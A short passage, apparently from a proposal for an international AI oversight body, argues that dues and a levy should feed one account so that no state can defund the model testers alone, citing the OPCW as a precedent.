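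Dues and the levy should feed the same account. If dues paid for the model testers, because the testers judge companies, and the levy paid for the chip inspectors, a state could cut off funding for the testers alone, as Russia tried to do to the OPCW's investigators. With a single account, any shortfall would be spread across the whole secretariat, and the director-general would decide what to protect.
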